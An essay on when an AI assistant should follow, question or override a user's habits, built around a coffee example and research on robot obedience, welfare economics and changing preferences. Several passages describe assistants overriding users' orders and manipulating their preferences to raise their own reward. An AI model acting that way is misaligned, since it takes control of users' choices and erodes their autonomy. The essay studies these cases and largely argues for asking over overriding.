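Cushman argues that this tendency is useful on average because instincts, habits and social norms usually lead to beneficial actions, even though nobody reasoned their way to them. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain kinds of seafood because of a taboo. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the women mostly don't avoid them for that reason. A woman who explained her behavior by deciding that the fish must be dangerous would be right about the fish, even though the danger wasn't why she avoided it. She could then work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick relative.

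A person who rationalizes her own behavior would be doing inverse reinforcement learning on herself, and mistakenly treating a habitual or customary action as planned. Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction.

Habits are a harder case than taboos, because Ana's habits and beliefs come from the same experiences. A habit might still contain something her beliefs lack, since she may have forgotten the experiences or never paid attention to them. Habit and planning also estimate value differently. A tennis player who has won many points by rushing to the net after her serve may do it habitually before she has thought of it as a tactic. If she asks herself why she does it, she gains a goal that she can plan with.

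Suppose Ana always walks past one lunch place to a farther one. She has forgotten that she twice waited 40 minutes at the nearer one. When she plans by comparing the menus, she rates the nearer place 7 and the farther place 6. An assistant that treated her habit as noise and her plan as the truth would book the nearer place, and she would wait again.

The same reasoning misleads her about the coffee. If she asks herself why she keeps ordering it, she may conclude that it can't be so bad for her. The habit reflects what was true last winter, and explaining it as a plan gives her a false belief about today. Cushman acknowledges that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that it helps on average. He also measures the benefit in biological fitness, which is not the same as a good life for Ana. In the vacation experiment, people adopted a preference even when there was no choice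 to learn from.

Rationalization also complicates asking her what she likes. Suppose her orders favor the hypothesis that she likes coffee by 2 to 1, and her saying so would normally favor it by another 3 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 6 to 1. If she says so only because she has noticed what she orders, the odds are still 2 to 1, and an assistant that multiplied the two ratios would count the same evidence twice. But rationalizing can also create a real liking. In experiments where people choose between two items they value about equally, they afterward value the chosen one more and choose it more often.

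### Acting well against one's own judgment

The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition on similar grounds. He argued in a 2014 article that the feelings behind intuitive judgments come from a learning system that builds expectations about risks and benefits and corrects them when they turn out wrong. A person's intuition can then respond to good reasons she can't put into words, though it can also be unreliable if her experience has been narrow or misleading.

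Railton's argument supports some automatic responses more than others. Melnikoff and Kurdi found that quick evaluations can change as soon as people learn new facts, which fits his view. Value-free habits don't fit it, because repetition strengthens them whether or not things go well. If Ana feels uneasy at the sight of a latte, Railton gives us a reason to take that feeling seriously, but much less reason to defer to an order she places without any feeling about it.

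Nomy Arpaly, also a philosopher, challenges the authority of considered judgment. She imagines Emily, who firmly believes she should get a doctorate in chemistry but becomes restless and unhappy in the program. The causes of her unhappiness are in fact good reasons for her to leave. Emily leaves and thinks of it as weakness, but Arpaly argues that she acts more rationally than she would have by following her judgment. Similarly, in Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly gives him moral credit because he is responding to Jim as a person, despite his stated principles.

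These cases seem convincing because we know what the good reasons are. A student who was just tired in her second year might leave in the same mood and regret it. To distinguish her from Emily, an assistant would have to judge for itself whether the reasons were good, which learning from behavior was supposed to avoid. Still, Arpaly's cases show that when a person acts against what she thinks she should do, the conflict is not always evidence that the action is a mistake.

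Suppose Ana thinks she should stay away from the café but keeps going back. If she goes because she has been lonely since her move and the people at the next table know her name, she has a good reason to go, even if she would call it a lack of willpower. If she goes only out of habit, she has no good reason.

### Where plans get their goals and options

Emily presumably had to plan her departure, and Huck thinks up lies to protect Jim, so neither is a case of habit defeating planning. People can also plan carefully to get something they don't approve of wanting, as a smoker might when driving across town to find an open shop. Muehlhauser's proposal depends on identifying the model-based system with what a person would accept on reflection, and the smoker example suggests that they are different.

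Planning also starts from goals and options that it didn't produce. Cushman points out that a person may seek revenge by instinct, or cocaine by habit, and then reason well about how to get it. Past learning determines which options she considers. Habit keeps people from wondering whether they could make coffee by putting bread in a toaster, and norms keep them from considering stealing a car to get to the airport. Without such limits, people would have too many possibilities to compare.

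Ana may therefore plan her order every morning and still choose badly. If she considers only a large or a small coffee at the counter, she can weigh the price, the caffeine and the pain, and sensibly order a small one without ever thinking of tea. She would probably pass a test for goal-directed control, because she would switch sizes if the price changed.

Some philosophers conclude that how a person divides up her options is part of what she values. If Ana always checks when her sister is free before planning a weekend, she shows that she cares about her sister, no matter how she would rate a visit. This seems plausible, but people also inherit ways of dividing up options that they would drop if someone pointed them out, and sorting options into large and small may be one of those.

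The best argument for planning is that it can use new information, such as the doctor's leaflet, as soon as Ana reads it. If her beliefs are right, this gives planning an advantage when the two systems conflict over facts, but it doesn't show that planning is right about what she should care about. With the coffee, both systems plausibly aim at the same thing, a pleasant drink that doesn't hurt, but only planning takes the gastritis into account. With the Sunday call, the plan for the evening and the pull of the photo may give different weight to her sister. Knowing which system is more accurate can't settle how much her sister should matter, and Ana may have to decide that herself.

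## When the assistant should follow, question or act against a habit

Just before eight, Ana's assistant can order coffee, order tea or ask her which she wants. As before, tea is worth 6 to her, and coffee is worth either 10 or only 2. Let $p$ be the assistant's probability that coffee is still worth 10. Ordering coffee has an expected value of $10p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + 8p$. If the assistant asks and she answers correctly, she gets coffee when it is worth 10 and tea when it isn't, so asking is worth $10p + 6(1-p)$, or $6 + 4p$, minus the value of the time and attention the question takes from her.

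| $p$ | Coffee | Tea | Asking, before its cost | Highest cost at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 9.98 | 6 | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.64 | 7.12 | 6 | 8.56 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The top two rows use the same evidence, three coffees in a row. An assistant that assumes Ana plans every order puts $p$ at about 0.998, and one that thinks habit selects 80 percent of her orders puts it at 0.64. The assistant that allows for habit should ask if she loses less than about 1.4 by being asked, roughly a third of the 4 she loses by drinking the wrong thing on a painful morning. The assistant that assumes she plans every order almost never asks, so if her stomach is sore, it brings her coffee and she loses 4 every day.

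Allowing for habit makes it worthwhile to ask her, but the assistant shouldn't bring tea without asking, because at 0.64 coffee is still the better guess. The first question is also worth much more than later ones. If her answer holds for 20 working mornings, asking once could gain her up to 29, so the assistant should ask early and not ask again until something changes.

Her answers won't be perfect, though. Suppose again that she says "tea" 90 percent of the time when tea is better for her and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. At a $p$ of 0.64, the question is then worth only about 0.5. Higher stakes make asking more valuable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that her new tablets react badly with coffee, which would make the coffee worth −40, and that she has read the label and knows whether they do. Coffee is still a better bet than tea, at 7.5 to 6, but asking is now worth 2.3.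 If a bad reaction only reduced the coffee's value to 2, asking would be worth 0.2.

Questions can also have drawbacks besides the time they take. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an AI agent that guided people's reflection in a randomized trial. When participants hesitated, the agent asked them again to decide, and those who got the most requests ended the study with the most doubts about their plans. None of the agent's other behaviors predicted a worse outcome. The doubts may have come first, since doubtful people hesitate more and so get more requests. Still, the result is a reason not to ask Ana every morning until she says tea. Current language models tend to make the opposite mistake. According to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), they rarely ask clarifying questions, fill in whatever a user leaves out, and answer with too much confidence.

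### When a robot should disobey

If Ana has already ordered coffee, an assistant that brings her tea is disobeying her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when disobedience could make a person better off. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and some of her orders are mistakes. The robot can carry out an order or do something else. As in the assistance game, only the person knows the reward function, but the robot can learn about it from her orders.

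"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the person can expect compared with having a robot that always obeys. The paper proves that this advantage is never negative if the robot has the right model of the person and chooses what is best on its current estimate of her reward. The advantage is zero throughout only if she never makes a mistake. The robot does better because it combines the evidence from many orders, whereas an obedient robot relies only on the latest one. If Ana loved coffee, planned her orders and tapped "tea" by accident one morning in eight, an assistant that had watched her for a month could correct the slip. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the long run, but the robot also learns more slowly from them.

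The proof assumes that the assistant has the right model of what the person cares about, and with a wrong model the gain can become a loss. Suppose the assistant thinks Ana cares only about the size of her coffee and wants either as much or as little as possible. She orders a medium because it fits the cup holder on her bicycle. Neither preference would lead her to choose a medium, so the assistant treats every order as a mistake and brings her a small or a large.

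Milli and colleagues found this effect in simulations with ten options that differed in ten features. A robot that overlooked some features the person cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered all of those features plus some irrelevant ones was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. So a designer who isn't sure what Ana cares about should include too many features in the model rather than too few.

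They also propose a self-check for robots. The robot obeys the first ten orders or so, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order were all it knew. With a good model and a simple method of estimation, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The assistant with the theory about size would fail this check within two weeks, so it would keep obeying and give Ana the medium she asked for.

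Ana's habit would pass, however, because coffee is a sensible order for someone who values it at 10. But if she tried to change by ordering tea after ten coffees, the assistant that assumes she plans would treat the order as a slip and bring her coffee, nine mornings in a row, before the evidence evened out. Even the assistant that allows for habit 80 percent of the time would overrule her first two teas. A record of routine orders cannot justify such certainty about her tastes, which supports Milli and colleagues' conclusion that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

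### Which choices to discount

Economists usually judge whether a policy makes people better off by looking at people's own choices, so they face the same difficulty as the assistant when those choices conflict. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) addresses this difficulty for addiction. It assumes that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it. In its model, a cue can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. In the "cold" mode, she weighs all the consequences, including that using today may make the hot mode more likely tomorrow. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) stresses that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake, so an observer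 can't dismiss all of it.

Bernheim and Rangel later proposed a general method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). It counts one option as clearly better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. The method never overrules a person's consistent choices, but it may not rank the options, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also notes. If Ana orders coffee on 73 percent of mornings and tea on the rest, neither counts as clearly better for her.

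An analyst can learn more from a person's choices by leaving some out, but needs a reason to exclude them. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices in which the person misunderstood her options because she wasn't paying attention, forgot a fact, predicted the consequences wrongly, or learned from experience more slowly than she could have. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we find out that he is blind, we should go by the choice he made when he heard everything. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. They know which side people drive on, and we don't infer from the step that they wanted to be hit.

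This works well if Ana's habit is a cached value, because a cached value is a case of learning too slowly. It works less well if the habit is value-free, because she may understand exactly what coffee will do to her and order it anyway, which isn't a failure to process information. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments that stop people from doing what they want might also count, but a designer would have to show that a coffee habit is one.

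They also see problems with some shortcuts. An analyst could go by what Ana does most often, but she may think clearly only in the rare situation. Or the assistant could ask her on Sunday which of her weekday choices to respect, but she is far from the coffee then and may just repeat what she thinks whenever she is far from it. Some people trust choices made at a distance because temptation is out of the way, while others think we appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of us. We can't tell from her choices alone who is right.

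Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the nudge, use a more ambitious standard, which is to make people better off *as judged by themselves*. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes this as an attempt to recover the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, without errors or lapses of self-control. By this standard, the assistant would bring Ana tea if she would be glad of it after thinking it over with the doctor's leaflet in her hand. It would not try to improve her by standards she doesn't share.

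Nobody can observe what Ana would choose if she made no errors, so an assistant could attribute to her whatever it thinks best. Bernheim and Rangel note that it is hard to find convincing objectives behind inconsistent choices, and say that this has led some economists, such as Robert Sugden, to reject choice as a basis for judging welfare. Ana's judgment may also depend on when she makes it. After a month of drinking tea, she might be glad of the change partly because the month has altered her tastes.

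### Helping someone whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might even have soothed her worries about her health, because that would make her easier to satisfy. She would end up happy with her diet, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

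They extend the usual model of states, actions and rewards so that the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. The designer then has to decide whose ratings count. Suppose Ana's stomach has healed, so that only taste matters. She now rates coffee 8 and tea 5. If the assistant talks her into ten mornings of tea, she will get to like it, and from then on she will rate tea 9 and coffee 4. Here are the totals over 50 mornings:

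| Who rates the mornings | Coffee throughout | Tea throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is now | 400 | 250 |
| Ana as she would be after the change | 200 | 450 |
| Ana as she is on each morning | 400 | 410 |

An assistant that goes by her present ratings keeps serving the habit. One that scores each morning by her ratings that day sounds just as respectful, but over 50 mornings it gets a higher total by changing her taste first. Over 30 mornings, the change doesn't raise its total, because she spends too many of them on tea she doesn't like yet. An assistant that goes by how she rates everything at the end prefers to change her taste over either period. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximize engagement to the assistant that uses each day's ratings, and the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings to the one that uses her ratings at the end.

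Relying on her first ratings isn't safe either, because it can lock in preferences she would otherwise have outgrown, and it can even change her. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even as he became miserable.

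The totals in the table can't show whether the influence is good. If we swapped the two drinks and a coffee chain ran the assistant, the assistant would have the same reason to turn a tea drinker into a coffee drinker, and most of us would like that less. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in one of their examples while keeping the mathematics the same.

They compare eight objectives, and each has a serious weakness. An assistant could go by what Ana would have wanted if the assistant had never existed, but then it couldn't help her improve on those preferences. A ban on influencing her preferences at all would leave it with little to do. Looking only one step ahead still allows clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. The designer could also choose one set of preferences as the right one, but would have to justify the choice, and the case of the poet shows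 that the assistant may still drive her away from those preferences.

Their own proposal is that the assistant should act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the assistant had done nothing. If the assistant does nothing, Ana drinks coffee. It may not switch her to tea, because present-day Ana would lose 150. It may get her the same coffee more cheaply, since no version of her objects to that. They concede that in many situations this rule would prevent the assistant from acting.

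The gastritis is an easier case than the change of taste. Suppose Ana rates tea at 6 and painful coffee at 2 both before and after the habit changes, and the habit is value-free. Replacing the habit then changes what she does but not her ratings, so every version of her is better off. If the assistant is right about the ratings, even this strict rule lets it help her switch.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that once a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what matching them would mean, and that a general assistant should instead follow the norms of a good assistant. A good human assistant who saw Ana clutching her stomach after every coffee would probably say something to her, and wouldn't secretly swap the cups.

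### Between obeying and overriding

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on chatbots that talk to vulnerable people, argues that developers treat the problem as a choice between safety and autonomy and leave the strategies in between largely unspecified. There are several such strategies for a habit like Ana's.

The assistant could begin by telling her what it has noticed, for example that her last four upset stomachs each followed a coffee. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a principle that the model should make clear any risks the person may not have considered and then respect her choice. Information helps most if she was planning with false beliefs and does little to change a value-free habit, but her reaction is useful evidence either way. If she switches to tea, she was probably misinformed. If she says she knows and orders coffee anyway,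 she may be acting out of habit, or she may think the coffee is worth the pain.

The assistant could then wait for a quiet moment, such as Sunday evening, away from the queue and the smell of coffee, and ask her what she wants. Her answer isn't final, for the reasons Bernheim and Rangel give, but she will at least have thought about it. The most useful question is probably what she would like the assistant to do on mornings when she orders coffee out of habit.

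If Ana wants to cut down, the assistant could change the cues by removing the "order again" button from her screen, putting tea at the top of the menu or suggesting a route that avoids the bakery. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a model in which cues suddenly reverse people's preferences about consumption, risk and waiting for rewards. Letrouit (2023), in *The economics of innate rewards*, treats each choice as a weighted average of model-free and model-based value, and proposes redesigning the places where people shop and reducing stress at work so that the model-free part counts for less. These are proposals, and we can't tell from either how much a rearranged menu would help her. The cue model is also meant to inform advertising, which could use the same cues to sell her more coffee.

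Rearranging a menu is a *nudge*, which changes what people do without removing any option. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises the objection that people need extra attention to get their full choice back. If Ana does want coffee, she now has to scroll for it, and she can't object to a change she hasn't noticed. It seems fair for the assistant to rearrange the menu if it tells her first and she can undo the change with one tap.

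The assistant could also help her build a tea habit, but it should be careful about ordering the tea for her. If it does, Ana isn't practicing anything, so a value-free coffee habit stays as strong as before, and she may go back to coffee on the first day she orders for herself. Reminding her at five to eight to order tea may help her more.

Abbas, Rho and colleagues (2025), in *Having Lunch Now*, tested an agent of this kind, which checked in regularly with 12 people for 14 days to help them plan and reflect on their days. Some accepted its suggestions or negotiated over them, and some resisted or stopped responding. The agent's faults included rigidity, speaking out of turn and promising more than it could do. With 12 people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether anyone's habits changed. But it suggests that an assistant with a plan for Ana has to let her negotiate over it.

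### Commitments and how strict to make them

*SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a system for controlling video use, describes how people who don't trust their future selves sometimes ask a tool to enforce their goals. One review covered 367 such tools. Those that are stricter or add more friction generally reduce screen time more, as users expect, but Apple's Screen Time lets people easily dismiss the limits they set.

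This is some of the most relevant evidence on changing digital habits, and it agrees with the earlier finding that people who could set their own limits used social media much less. But lower screen time shows only that people used their devices less. It doesn't show that they are better off or that the habit has weakened, since the habit may return when the tool is removed.

A strict block on a habit also prevents the habitual choice when it would be the better one. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to block coffee orders. On 90 percent of mornings her stomach is bad and coffee is worth 2, and on the other 10 percent it is fine and coffee is worth 10. If she ordered coffee every day, she would average 2.8. A strict block gives her tea every day, which is worth 6. With a block she can lift, she gets coffee on all the good mornings, but out of habit she also lifts it on a share $x$ of the bad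 ones. She then averages $6.4 - 3.6x$, so the looser block is better for her only if she lifts it on fewer than one bad morning in nine. If she lifts it on one in three, she averages 5.2 and would do better with the strict block.

Ana may have some idea which block she needs. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) points out that people who know they will be tempted value ways of binding themselves, such as not keeping junk food at home, while people who are unsure what the future holds prefer to stay flexible. So if the assistant offers both, Ana's choice shows which problem she thinks she has. This won't work if she doesn't realize she orders from habit, because she will see no reason to bind herself.

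If the assistant accepts a commitment, it should agree on the terms with the user at the start, including how the user can end it. Alice's case is hard mostly because she never said what should happen if she changed her mind. A rule letting her cancel the block any evening, effective the next morning, would stop a habitual tap at eight but leave her free to reconsider.

### The case against overriding

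The simplest reason not to override a habit is that the assistant is often wrong about it. Suppose 5 percent of Ana's routines are out of date, and the assistant flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the rest. Only about a third of the routines it flags are out of date. If it overrode them all, it would spoil about two good routines for each outdated one it fixed. One of the good ones might be her habit of walking past the lunch place where she once waited 40 minutes. If it asks instead, a false alarm only means she has to answer a question. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that few routines are out of date, since people report that most of their habitual actions match their intentions.

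The assistant's mistakes will also follow a pattern. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that predicted how people would vote with models that voted in people's interests, varying the weight given to the long term. When the models put more weight on the long term, their votes agreed more with experts on well-understood issues, but leaned more toward the models' own default opinions on issues without clear agreement. Choosing a drink is different from voting on policy, but the pattern probably carries over. An assistant that acts for Ana's long-term good may be reliable about gastritis, where doctors agree, and much less reliable about whether she should spend Sunday evenings on the phone with her sister.

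People may also defer to an assistant too easily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an AI system judged people's spending, substance use, dating and gaming, and told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what mattered to them. The users kept asking for its approval, accepted its verdicts and often took over its language. Someone who already lets an assistant order her breakfast could start doing the same without noticing. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which discusses systems that infer motives from behavior, warns that AI systems tend to present subjective judgments with authority, so even a tentative guess can sound like a diagnosis. It adds that users may be uncomfortable with how much a system has worked out about them. An assistant can ask "Same as usual, or tea today?" to get the same information without telling the user "You order this out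 of habit," which is personal and may be wrong.

Overriding a habit can also defeat its own purpose. *Adaptive Capitulation* notes that overly restrictive systems lead people to disengage or find ways around them. If Ana's assistant refuses to order coffee, she can buy it at the counter, and the assistant will no longer influence or see what she drinks.

An assistant can do all this and still disagree with her. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should offer a mode, for users who choose it, that serves their long-term well-being even when this means telling them something unwelcome. In this mode, the assistant should state its aims and give reasons when it pushes back, and users should be able to overrule it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their lives, applies similar standards to important decisions. An assistant loses 8 points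 for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, 4 for steering the user subtly and 2 for failing to say that the decision is hers. Saying so would be tiresome when she is only choosing a cup of coffee, but the larger penalties make sense for small decisions too.

For borderline cases, *The Intercepted Self* (2025) offers a test: the user should recognize what the assistant does for her as something she would or could have done herself. Ordering tea on a morning when Ana has said her stomach hurts would probably pass, but canceling her coffee because her heart rate was up would not. By the broader standard in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), assistance is good if it widens people's real opportunities to pursue their own plans without paternalism or deception. Adding tea to a menu where Ana had only ever noticed two sizes of coffee would meet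 that standard.

Some overrides are still justified. If a visitor to London is about to step in front of a bus, we pull him back without asking. There is no time to ask, the harm would be severe and permanent, we have good evidence that he hasn't seen the bus, and pulling him back does almost no harm if we are wrong. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Bernheim and Rangel also accept that nearly all choices may be suspect for young children and people with severe dementia. They suggest relying instead on the choices of people who are otherwise similar but whose judgment is sound. An adult with a coffee habit makes many choices that nobody has reason to doubt, so the assistant can rely on those, and it has time to ask before the next morning's coffee.
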